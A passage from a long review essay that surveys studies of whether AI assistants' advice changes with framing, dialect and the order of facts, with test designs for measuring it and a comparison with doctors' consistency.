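People also ask assistants what somebody else's behaviour means. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short questions about ambiguous situations, half in the first person and half in the third. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered all 24, giving 72 replies. The models developed the narrator's interpretation into a firmer conclusion in 13 of 36 replies to first-person questions (36%) and 7 of 36 replies to third-person ones (19%). They replaced it with a different but equally definite interpretation in 3 first-person and 6 third-person cases.

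Differences this small could easily be due to chance. One researcher did all the coding, and the study reports no measure of agreement. The questions were also only loosely matched. In one example, an employee with an unusually cold supervisor asks, "Am I overthinking this?", which invites reassurance. The comparable third-person question, about a student with a distant teacher, asks only what might be going on.

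Only 9 of the 72 replies treated the situation as uncertain. The others settled on an interpretation or gave advice that depended on one. If a supervisor's coldness could mean several things, the most consistent reply to both tellings might be to say that the reason isn't clear yet and give advice that makes sense whatever it is.

### Legal questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US appeals cases that had divided the judges, with one dissenting. A model summarised each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one with the best arguments for each side. The researchers then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro which side should win, giving each model the identical text 20 times at a temperature of zero.

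Claude changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed because the model weighted the two sides' arguments differently in each run. One case about free speech in advertising, for example, depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, which is a matter of judgement.

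These percentages describe chance variation, because each problem was told the same way every time. Like any count of changes over many runs, they also overstate how often two requests would get different answers. If 20 answers split 19 to 1, two picked at random will disagree only 10% of the time, rising to 44% for a 14 to 6 split.

The questions were deliberately difficult, and the models are now old. The court's decision was also a poor guide to the right answer. GPT-4o agreed with it 53.9% of the time, Claude 52.9% and Gemini 46.4%. The models agreed with one another more often, in 70 to 79% of comparisons. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, which would make the models agree with each other but disagree with the court.

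A client's first message is very different from those summaries. A worker who has lost a job and writes mostly about the manager is unlikely to include the employer's best argument. Researchers have asked models yes-or-no legal questions in different dialects, but testing the advice this client would get would require retelling the whole story.

The fact sheet would include the date of the dismissal letter, and the changed-fact control would move that date so that the deadline for a claim had passed. The tester would record whether the assistant advised the client each time to file a claim, negotiate or see a lawyer, and how soon. For a question as finely balanced as the 14-to-6 example, the tester would need to run each telling many times.

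## Does advice change with dialect?

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. Most research on dialect and language models concerns African American English (AAE), also called African American Vernacular English, which many but not all Black Americans speak. Linguists have known since the 1970s that AAE follows consistent rules and is not a faulty version of standard English, as De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, explain. In the chest-pain case, three of those rules might produce these invented sentences:

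| Feature | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | "My chest be tight on the stairs" | It is regularly tight on the stairs |
| Dropped "is" or "are" (zero copula) | "My chest tight" | It is tight, often meaning right now |
| Multiple negation | "I ain't had no pain in my arm" | I have had no pain in my arm |

These rules affect the meaning of details that matter for the advice. A reader who takes "be" for an error could mistake a recurring symptom for one that is happening now, and one who thinks two negatives make a positive would think the man was reporting arm pain when he was denying it.

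Dialect could change advice because the model misreads the grammar, or because it interprets the message correctly but infers who wrote it and treats that person differently. Developers need to know which is happening, because training on more African American English should reduce misreading but might also make the writer's background easier to infer.

### What models associate with a dialect

In the 1960s, psychologists had listeners rate recordings without revealing that several were of the same person speaking different languages or dialects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature*) adapted this "matched guise" method to language models. The researchers gave models texts in African American English (AAE) and standard English, including pairs with the same meaning,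 and never mentioned race.

The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the AAE speakers. In a hypothetical murder case, they also chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. Training with human feedback widened the gap between these hidden associations and the models' explicit statements about Black people. The models tested are now several generations old.

Newer studies find similar associations. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, gave ten open models 260 statements in four varieties of English and measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with positive or negative words. All ten linked AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than they did standard American English. The models favoured Nigerian Standard English over the American standard when judging a possible tenant, but not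 when judging a possible roommate. Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English point to the same nationality and race, so the difference in how the models treated them suggests that a dialect's prestige matters too.

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 Mini strongly associated German dialect with being uneducated, both when choosing descriptive words and when making decisions about people.

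Asking a model to reason first does not reliably reduce the difference between dialects. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), when one model reasoned step by step, its replies expressed trust in the standard English speaker 14 times out of 15 and in the African American English speaker 2 times out of 15. With another model, the same instruction removed the difference on a question about jobs.

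None of these studies measured advice. A model could associate a dialect with carelessness and still tell the man to call an ambulance.

### Four ways to signal the same identity

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of advice, reported in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to ask for, and whether something such as unpaid overtime was illegal. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

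The researchers signalled that the user was Black or white in four ways. They supplied a first name, an earlier conversation with a user from that group, or an explicit label such as "User is a Black male", or they translated the question into AAE. For each question, they subtracted the model's answer without any signal from its answer with one. They then checked whether two signals of the same identity shifted the answers to the same questions in the same direction:

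| Signals compared | Average correlation between shifts |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Two collections of earlier conversations | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other signals | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other signals | about 0.49 |

By contrast, the shifts for Black and white users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of signal was the same. The type of signal therefore mattered more than the identity it conveyed.

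Part of this pattern comes from the design. The study covers 14.8 million prompts, but only 14,440 of them are in dialect. Each list has 100 names associated with Black people, and averaging over them removes most of the random variation. Each question has only one dialect version, so its dialect results can't be averaged in the same way. The researchers also subtracted the same baseline answers to calculate every shift, so random variation in the baseline affects all of them.

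Suppose no signal had any real effect, and let v be the random variance of an answer to one version of a question. The baseline contributes v to every shift, and the dialect answer adds another v of its own:

- correlation between two name lists: v / √(v × v) = 1
- correlation between names and dialect: v / √(v × 2v) = 0.71

The near-perfect agreement between name lists is therefore weak evidence that the lists have the same effect. The 0.49 for dialect is below 0.71, so dialect probably affects answers differently from the other signals, but the contrast is smaller than it looks.

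### When the direction changes

Tonneau and colleagues also compared average answers for Black and white users. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice they examined, the results for at least two signals disagreed about which group did better, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. For example, GPT-5.2 told Black users that something was illegal 4.1% less often than it told white users with one signal, and 2.4% more often with another.

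A test that used only one signal would have found a different direction from the majority of signals in 32.4% of cases. Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations. But the majority is not necessarily right, because three of the signals are lists of names that give almost identical results, so it effectively counts the same result three times.

The researchers also asked the models to guess each user's race. Llama guessed "Black" for 14.5% of the dialect prompts and GPT-5.2 did for 9.7%. OLMo never guessed "Black", yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower when the question was in AAE. Wording can evidently change an answer even when a model shows no sign of identifying the user's race.

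There is some evidence that inferred race matters too. Within the dialect prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended about $6,200 more when it guessed the user was Black than when it guessed the user was white, while Llama recommended about $11,100 less. But this analysis did not hold the job and city constant. Some place names may have affected both the guess about race and the recommended salary, especially since the translator sometimes used nicknames such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago.

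### What can a test with one signal show?

A test that changes only names may find no bias and still miss a large effect of dialect. Similarly, a change in advice after a dialect rewrite does not show that the model treats Black users differently in general. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signals that people really use and reporting each result separately, because an average could hide effects in opposite directions.

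The dialect signal rewrites the question, whereas the other three signals add text before it. Some of its effect may therefore come from rewording in general, and the study had no matched neutral paraphrase to separate the effect of dialect from that of rewording. Random variation is less likely to explain the average differences. When the researchers repeated a sample of the GPT-5.2 prompts five times, average answers varied 5 to 18 times as much between signals as between runs.

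The study's answer format limits what it can show about advice. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No" to the health and legal questions, and only with a number to the salary questions. "Yes, go to hospital now" and "Yes, book an appointment next month" would both count as "Yes", so a dangerous difference in urgency would not show up. A yes-or-no answer about whether an employer is breaking the law also gives a worker no advice on what to do about it. Tonneau and colleagues cite two studies of open-ended answers that also found results that differed by signal, so the format probably did not cause this pattern.

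### Which grammar rules cause trouble?

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, looked for which grammar rules lower the accuracy of models' answers. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that converts standard English into other varieties by applying documented grammar rules. For example, it turns "She is always studying" into "She always be studying". Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini answered three sets of general-knowledge and science questions in seven varieties of English.

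Pan and colleagues report losses of up to about 20%, but only on questions the model had answered correctly in standard English, where a rewrite can only lower accuracy. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Gemma 2B lost 21.6% of its correct answers when the questions were in Singaporean English. Its overall accuracy was 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. For GPT-4o mini, converting the questions to AAE lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 to 2.3 points.

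Three rules did much of the damage:

- zero copula, or dropping a form of "to be"
- existential "it", as in "It's a man at the door" for "There's a man at the door"
- "y'all" in place of "you"

In AAE, Appalachian English and Southern English, each of these rules alone accounted for 64 to 85% of the loss on the questions where it applied. This supports the misreading explanation, since exam questions give a model little reason to treat the writer differently. But "y'all" usually addresses more than one person, so a program that replaces every "you" with it may produce sentences that no speaker would write.

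### Dialect can change what the assistant looks up

Many assistants search for documents before answering, so dialect can affect advice before the model starts to reason. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested six search systems on 112,165 replies from doctors on a health website. They took 4,999 questions from patients in standard English, made three AAE versions of each, and recorded how high each system ranked the doctor's original reply. The score was 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on.

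All six systems scored lower on the AAE versions, by 0.023 to 0.051 on average. They also did worse on 647 real questions that a classifier had identified as AAE than on standard English ones, although for one system the difference could be due to chance. The gap was generally larger for the real questions, but the AAE questions covered different topics, with more about periods and babies, so dialect may not explain all of it.

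Translating the AAE questions back into standard English did not close the gap. A lower rank does not necessarily mean worse advice, since another doctor's reply might be just as useful. But if the search fails to return a page about chest pain at rest, even a model that interprets the dialect perfectly has less information to base its advice on.

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested an email assistant running on gpt-5.6-terra with requests converted into Indian, Singaporean, Black South African and Nigerian English. Accuracy on questions about past emails, which was 92.8% before conversion, fell by 2.6 to 3.9 points, or 3.0 on average. The share of searches that found the right email fell by only 0.9 points on average, so most of the loss came after the search.

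This study also included plain rewrites in standard English, which changed accuracy on the same questions by no more than half a point, so ordinary paraphrasing is unlikely to explain the dialect results. On tasks that required the assistant to use tools, the results varied more between dialects. Success fell by 14.7 points in Indian English and not at all in Black South African English, but this part of the study used only 50 conversations.

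### Who writes the dialect?

The general checks for retellings apply to dialect too, but they can't show whether anyone would really write the message. Rule-based conversion, machine translation and rewriting by native speakers produce different text and can give different results.

Rule-based text can contain dialect features more often than real conversation does. Chen and colleagues set Multi-VALUE to its maximum density, so it applied its rules as often as it could. De Timmerman and colleagues looked for five features of AAE in 100 five-turn excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers. Thirty-seven excerpts contained none of the five, and habitual "be" appeared in only 14 of the 500 turns.

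Converting questions into dialect can also produce nonsense. One of Tang and colleagues' questions became "Hi docta, how might can that renal functions be monitored". They acknowledge that such errors probably exaggerate the effect of dialect in their converted questions.

Machine translation can also produce odd phrasing. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to translate, and one native speaker checked all 546 pieces of text used to build the dialect prompts, correcting only two. One approved translation was "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days." In AAE, "done" usually marks something as completed, so this is an odd way to describe a symptom that may still be going on.

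Models distort AAE more when they write it freely. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, compared text from three models with people's interviews and tweets. Multiple negation appeared in about 5% of sentences in the human interviews but 0.2% of GPT-4o mini's interview sentences. In tweets, Llama 3 8B used "ain't" more than three times as often as people did.

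The invented interviews often mentioned poverty, absent fathers and violent neighbourhoods, although the instructions asked for none of these. If a model added such details to the chest-pain message, the test would no longer measure dialect alone.

A model can recognise a dialect without writing it well. Of three model set-ups tested on De Timmerman and colleagues' excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at finding AAE features but used the least AAE when it continued the conversations. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models similarly favoured standard English continuations, even after a real tweet in AAE.

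### The cost of human-written dialect

For ReDial, a set of 1,216 paired questions, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 AAE speakers to rewrite programming, maths, logic and planning problems. Other speakers checked that the text sounded natural, and people who did not speak AAE checked that it kept the essential information. The models date from 2024:

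| Model | Standard English | AAE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 |

About 9 of the 11.6 points GPT-4o lost came from the 240 planning problems, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o to reason step by step, its overall loss shrank to 4.3 points. o1, which always reasons before answering, had the smallest loss of the three, so newer reasoning models may well do better.

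Human-written AAE lowered accuracy considerably more than rule-based conversion did, even when the program added as many dialect features as it could. Speakers change phrases as well as grammar. One writer replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up". Such changes are realistic, but they can make an instruction less precise. Lin and colleagues did not ask people to rewrite the problems informally in standard English, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from informal wording rather than dialect. Models may also have seen the original problems in training, which would give the standard English versions an advantage.

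Artificial dialect can therefore make the effect look too small, as in ReDial, or too large, as Tang and colleagues suspect their own conversions did. Testers can't assume that the effect they measure with converted text is a minimum.

### Other Englishes and other languages

Tests of medical AI in other dialects have been small. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed 80% of cases correctly in standard English, 65% in Nigerian Pidgin and 60% in English influenced by Yoruba. A second model, NatLAS, dropped from 85% accuracy in standard English to 55% in Pidgin, and gave a different diagnosis in half the cases. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 20 cases, so the size of these drops is very uncertain.

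Arabic shows a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) reports that every Arabic-capable model tested did worse on average in five regional dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Command R7B Arabic, for example, scored 52.7% in the dialects, 57.7% in Modern Standard Arabic and 67.4% in English.

Changing the whole language can also affect how urgent the advice is. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), a model recommended the emergency room in 9 of 30 replies in English and none of 30 in Hindi, though it rated severity almost the same in both.

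### Does the effect survive in current models?

The best evidence on current models suggests that dialect rarely changes a diagnosis when the record is complete. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (Xia, 2026) rewrote 400 real hospital cases in six styles, one of them dialectal, in Chinese and English, and tested each model on every version three times. Across the six styles, accuracy in English ranged only from 98.0 to 98.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, from 98.4 to 99.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 97.2 to 97.7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

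Xia also shows how scoring can create a false dialect effect. When patients used simple, colloquial language, the models often repeated the patient's own words, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest" instead of "retrosternal crushing pain". Because the scoring counted medical keywords, the models appeared to lose 6.85 points' worth of information.

The test was easy, however, because it covered 35 common conditions with typical symptoms and gave the models the hospital department the patient had gone to. A patient in cardiology, for example, probably has a heart problem. The English "dialect" was a mixture of colloquial and regional expressions, not a particular variety such as AAE.

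Xia's evidence on the rest of the reply, including what the models recommended doing next, is weaker because the study compared whole replies by the share of words they had in common. Replies to the dialectal and neutral versions overlapped slightly less than repeated replies to the neutral version. The difference was 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the margin of 0.05 that Xia had set in advance. But replies with similar wording can give different advice, so the study could have missed a change in how urgent the advice was.

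## Does advice change with the order of the facts?

AI models often give different answers when the same facts come in a different order. Most of the measured effect comes from conversations in which the model answers before it has all the facts. There is less evidence about single messages that contain all the facts, and the effect there may be small.

### One message or several

The man with chest tightness could send his whole story in one message, with this morning's episode at rest either first or last, and the assistant would have every fact before it replied. Or he could start by sending only "My chest goes tight on the stairs." If the assistant then suggests a GP appointment, he may close the app without mentioning the episode at rest, in which case the order has changed which facts the advice is based on.

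The order of events is sometimes one of the facts the advice depends on. Chest tightness that came only on the stairs and now comes at rest is getting worse, while the opposite order could mean it is easing. A tester who shuffles undated sentences can therefore change the problem by accident. Putting a time in each sentence, such as "three hours ago", keeps the order of events clear however the sentences are arranged.

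Models can react to the order of facts even when the facts are dated. Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Temporal Information Structure on Causal Explanations*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 764 statements about events such as tobacco policies and asked them to explain trends in US lung cancer. Even when every statement included its correct year, the explanations fitted the trends better if the list was in chronological order. With a shuffled list, the models made more use of the events they had picked as evidence. The researchers ran each version 20 times per model, but they shuffled the list with a fixed random seed, so the results may partly reflect one particular order. The results also may not carry over to a patient's message, which is very different from a list of 764 events.

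### Answering before the evidence is in

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of facts affects a model that can make a diagnosis before seeing them all. They split each of 1,050 published case reports into about 26 facts and gave these one at a time to nine open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. After each fact, the model could either wait for the next one or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses.

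For every case, the researchers marked a sufficiency boundary, the earliest point at which the facts so far rule out all nine wrong diagnoses. In one case, a 56-year-old man has been losing his hearing for a year. The first eight facts leave several diagnoses possible, and the ninth, a tangle of fungal threads seen under the microscope, leaves only one. Three other models placed the boundary independently, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. On average, the boundary fell at about the 21st fact.

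They then shuffled only the facts before the boundary, in up to four ways per case. Depending on the model, the final outcome changed in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons between the original order and a shuffled one. A change was either two different diagnoses or a diagnosis in one order and no answer in the other.

Much of this comes from models answering early. Suppose that 20 facts come before the boundary and a model answers after five. If the shuffle is completely random, the first five facts in the two orders will share only 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 facts on average. The model then bases its diagnosis on mostly different evidence, so a different answer is unsurprising. Qwen3-8B answered before the boundary in 99.1% of cases, and Kimi K2.5, which did so least often, in 15.8%.

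Comparisons in which the model waited until the boundary both times are a fairer test of order alone, because the model had then received the same facts. The probabilities it gave to the ten diagnoses were nearly the same in both orders, with an average difference of 0.009 to 0.044 on a scale where 0 means identical and 0.69 is the maximum. The final outcome still differed in 3.6 to 20.6% of these comparisons. The lowest figure rests on only seven cases, because Qwen3-8B rarely waited. The three models with the highest figures were also the ones that most often gave no answer, in roughly a third of cases, so some of the remaining changes are probably between giving an answer and giving none.

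Random variation could account for some of these changes too. As Feng and colleagues describe the order experiment, it did not repeat the same order, so it can't show how often outcomes change by chance. The nearest control kept the order and changed only the letters that labelled the diagnoses, and this changed the outcome in 9.7 to 28.8% of cases. Shuffling the facts changed more outcomes in every model than relabelling did in any of them, so the overall effect of shuffling is probably real. But the 3.6 to 20.6% among models that had received all the facts is no higher than the effect of relabelling, so order may account for little of it.

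Another experiment supports the explanation that models do worse because they stop too early. Feng and colleagues reran the cases in which a model had answered too early, but blocked any answer before the boundary. Accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Letting models reason before each decision had the opposite effect. With reasoning switched on, seven models answered early in 94.1 to 99.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 28.5%.

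Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested separately, had a different problem, giving no answer in 59.8% of cases. Shuffling changed its outcome in 44.5% of cases. The researchers then added a system that looks up medical knowledge and checks the evidence for a diagnosis before submitting it. With this system, shuffling changed the outcome in only 2.9% of cases, and accuracy rose from 34.2% to 85.3%. Models can evidently become much less sensitive to order when a separate system controls when they answer, although the extra medical knowledge may also have helped.

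### The pull of a laboratory result

Some facts seem to prompt an answer more than others. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told models to wait until they had enough information, then moved the laboratory results to different points in a ten-turn case. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer on the turn the results appeared in 75.0% of cases when that was turn 2, 13.9% when it was turn 5, and 8.3% when it was turn 10. With results at turn 2, the rate was 88.0% for diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory tests and 45.5% for others.

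These figures exaggerate how strongly the results prompt the model to answer. By turn 5 or 10, the model had often answered already, so it could not give its first answer then. In similar nine-turn cases, GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average. A better comparison would be how often the model answers at turn 2 when a different fact arrives then. The sample was also probably small, since the percentages match 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36.

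Fang and colleagues have stronger evidence on when the user asks the question. They compared cases in which the model saw the question at the start with cases in which it saw the question only after all the facts. This table gives accuracy on 600 exam-style cases:

| Model | All in one message | Question first: first answer | Question first: last answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 93.2% | 91.2% |
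| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 95.3% | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |

The two middle columns appear to leave out cases in which the model never answered. This matters mainly for Claude, which gave no answer in 21.7% of cases.

GPT-5-mini's first answers were 19 points less accurate than its answers to a single message, but it recovered almost all of that loss once it had received all the facts and could revise its answer. A user who acts on the first reply doesn't benefit from that recovery. The man with chest tightness would therefore do better to describe everything before asking what to do.

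### Losing track in conversation

Philippe Laban and colleagues had already documented a broader problem in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. According to *SeDT* (2026), they found that models do systematically worse when a task's details come out over several turns than when one message specifies everything.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) report in *Found in Conversation* that even leading models still show this gap. They also trained small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to a drawn-out conversation as they would to a single complete message. The trained models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. Each model served as its own teacher, so it must already have had the ability it failed to use in conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) similarly attributes the gap to a failure to understand what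 the user wants rather than a lack of capability.

Fang and colleagues' results suggest that in diagnosis, much of the loss in accuracy comes from models answering too soon. By the last turn, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were less than two points below their single-message accuracy. But the medical model Med42-v2-70B was still 18 points below its own, and 7 points below even when the question came last. Weaker models may also have trouble combining facts from several turns. In these cases, too, the simulated user only adds information, whereas real users correct themselves and change the subject.

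In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and also found large losses over several turns. However, they spread the possible answers across the turns, rather than the patient's facts. Models that had at first declined to answer later accepted wrong suggestions about as readily as correct ones. These results are evidence about how easily a late suggestion sways a model, but they provide little evidence about the effect of symptom order.

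None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in the newest assistants.

### The same facts in reverse

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) had the model answer at set points instead of choosing when to answer. DeepSeek V3.2 first read a complete case and ranked the six facts it considered most useful for the diagnosis. In fresh requests, it then diagnosed the case from the patient's initial complaint plus the first fact, then the first two, and so on up to all six. The score is the share of these six diagnoses that were correct, averaged over 100 cases. It was 70.3% with the most useful fact first and 44.3% with the order reversed, a difference of 26 points (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 32.0).

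A model that ignored order completely could still show a gap like this. Suppose that one fact settles the diagnosis and the other five add nothing:

- decisive fact first: six of six diagnoses correct, a score of 100%
- decisive fact last: one of six diagnoses correct, a score of 17%

With all six facts, the model is right in both orders. The 26 points therefore mainly measure how early the model gets the useful facts. That matters to someone who might stop after two messages, but it does not show that order matters once the assistant has all the facts. Comparing only the sixth diagnosis in each order would test that.

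In one of Ling's cases, the order of the facts may have affected the diagnosis. A 44-year-old woman had a harmless skin growth called a dermatofibroma, and the model had three further facts about it: shaving irritated it, it did not hurt, and it was on her shin. The model got the diagnosis wrong with these facts in one order and right with them in another. This could be chance, since 9.1% of results changed between right and wrong when Ling gave models the same complete cases a second time, even at a temperature of zero.

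### Why order might matter inside a model

Recent work on how models look up facts offers a possible mechanism. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave small models lists such as "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and recorded how a model's internal state changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Zhou averaged this change over many lists, then added the average to the model's state while the model answered a question about a new list with different names and foods.

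A change learned from facts about Alice and Bob often made the model answer questions about Petra and Freya with the fact in the matching position. In lists of four facts, this happened in 84.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with at most 0.01% for random changes of the same size. If the models found facts by name, the change should not have worked for new names. They seem to have turned "What does Bob eat?" into something like "What is the second fact?"

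The intervention worked best for the first fact in a list and became less reliable towards the middle. In most lists, reliability rose slightly at the end. People show a similar pattern when they recall a list. If the same thing happens in ordinary use, a symptom in the middle of a long message could influence the advice less than one at the start.

That is still a guess, because the models had at most 32 billion parameters and mostly read lists with a fixed sentence pattern. The success rates fell to 44.5% for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama when they read short paragraphs with unrelated sentences mixed in. The models also had to look up only one fact, whereas deciding how urgently the man needs help means weighing several together. Zhou suggests only that the mechanism may help explain why reordering the premises changes reasoning.

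### Six orders instead of 720

To test order in a single message, a tester first writes each fact as a sentence that makes sense anywhere. For the chest-pain case, the sentences could be:

- **A:** I'm a man of 58.
- **B:** For the past two days my chest has gone tight when I climb stairs.
- **C:** Three hours ago my chest went tight for ten minutes while I was sitting down, and I was sweating.
- **D:** My father had a heart attack at 55.
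- **E:** I have had no pain in my arms.
- **F:** I have not fainted.

Six sentences have 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 possible orders. Testing all of them on 100 cases would take 72,000 replies before any repeats. A Latin square needs only six orders, because it puts each fact in each position exactly once:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | F | C | E | D |
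| 2 | B | C | A | D | F | E |
| 3 | C | D | B | E | A | F |
| 4 | D | E | C | F | B | A |
| 5 | E | F | D | A | C | B |
| 6 | F | A | E | B | D | C |

The simplest Latin square moves the first letter to the end each time (ABCDEF, BCDEFA and so on). But B directly follows A in five of the six orders, so the tester cannot separate the effect of A's position from the effect of having B next to it. In the square above, every fact comes directly after every other fact exactly once. Orders 4, 5 and 6 also reverse orders 1, 2 and 3, so each fact comes before each of the others in half of the orders.

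Some placements still always occur together. For example, whenever C is third, D is first. To deal with this, the tester can assign the letters to the facts at random in each new case and record which letter the decisive fact received.

With 100 cases, six orders and five runs of each, the test produces 3,000 replies. The estimated effect of order is any disagreement between orders beyond the noise floor. The tester can also group the replies by the position of the decisive fact. If the assistant advises emergency care in 96% of replies when that fact comes first and 88% when it comes fourth, the fact has less influence on its advice in the middle of the message. Each order also needs a changed-fact control, which here replaces C with "I have had no tightness while sitting still." Doctors can read the same six orders, since their judgement may depend on order too.

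To test conversations, the tester sends the same sentences one at a time and records the first advice the assistant gives, how many facts it had received by then, and its advice after the sixth fact. If the first advice varies with the order but the final advice does not, the assistant is answering too early. If the final advice also varies by more than the noise floor, the assistant is treating the same facts differently because of when it received them. This fixed schedule suits assistants that ask few questions, because an assistant that asks many partly determines the order of the facts.

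## Are human professionals steadier?

Suppose an assistant changes its advice in 12% of cases when patients tell their stories differently. That is a reason to prefer a doctor only if doctors change their advice less often. Experiments since the 1980s show that doctors also react to the order of the facts, to framing and to a diagnosis someone else has suggested. In the best direct comparison, practising physicians were steadier than most of the models when a patient's tone changed, but those models are now old.

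### Noise in professional judgement

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish bias, the average error in one direction, from noise, the unwanted scatter that remains. When a judgement has a correct value, the two combine like this:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Errors that cancel out on average therefore still count in full. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, give the example of two men who visit the same heart clinic with the same chest pain. One hears that he has strained a muscle, and the other gets a referral for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The difference could come from any of three kinds of noise:

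| Kind of noise | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | How cautious professionals are on average | One doctor refers far more patients than the other |
| Stable pattern noise | How a professional reacts to a particular kind of case | A doctor who once missed a serious diagnosis in a farmer now refers every farmer |
| Occasion noise | The same professional's judgement at different times | A doctor running late settles for a muscle strain |

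Occasion noise is the human counterpart of a model's noise floor. The other two kinds of noise are differences between professionals, which can arise even when they all have the same facts.

Dlugos and colleagues found 14 studies of noise in medical decisions. They identified level noise in eight and pattern noise in seven, including occasion noise in three. These counts are weak evidence of how common each kind is, because none of the studies used the concept and two reviewers had to assign the labels. The search also required the words "noise" or "random variability", although the reviewers note that researchers usually call the same thing inter-rater or intra-rater reliability.

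One of the 14, a survey of surgeons by Rutkow and colleagues, gives a rough baseline for human inconsistency. Surgeons gave opinions on 19 written cases and later judged the same cases again. In 12 of the 19, at least a fifth of the responses reversed. Agreement between surgeons exceeded 90% in only five of the 19 cases, but it exceeded 95% in eight of nine separate control cases. Human inconsistency, like a model's, evidently depends heavily on how finely balanced the cases are.

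### Does the order of the facts sway doctors?

Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, sent 400 randomly selected family physicians a written case about a young woman with pain on urinating, and 315 returned usable answers. Her history and examination pointed to a urinary infection, but her laboratory results did not. One randomly chosen group read the history and examination first, and the other read the laboratory results first.

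After learning only her complaint, both groups put the probability of an infection at about 67 to 68%. Once they had read everything, the average was 50.9% among physicians who read the laboratory results last and 59.1% among those who read the history and examination last. This difference in order changed the odds of an infection by a factor of about 1.4, as a weak piece of evidence would.

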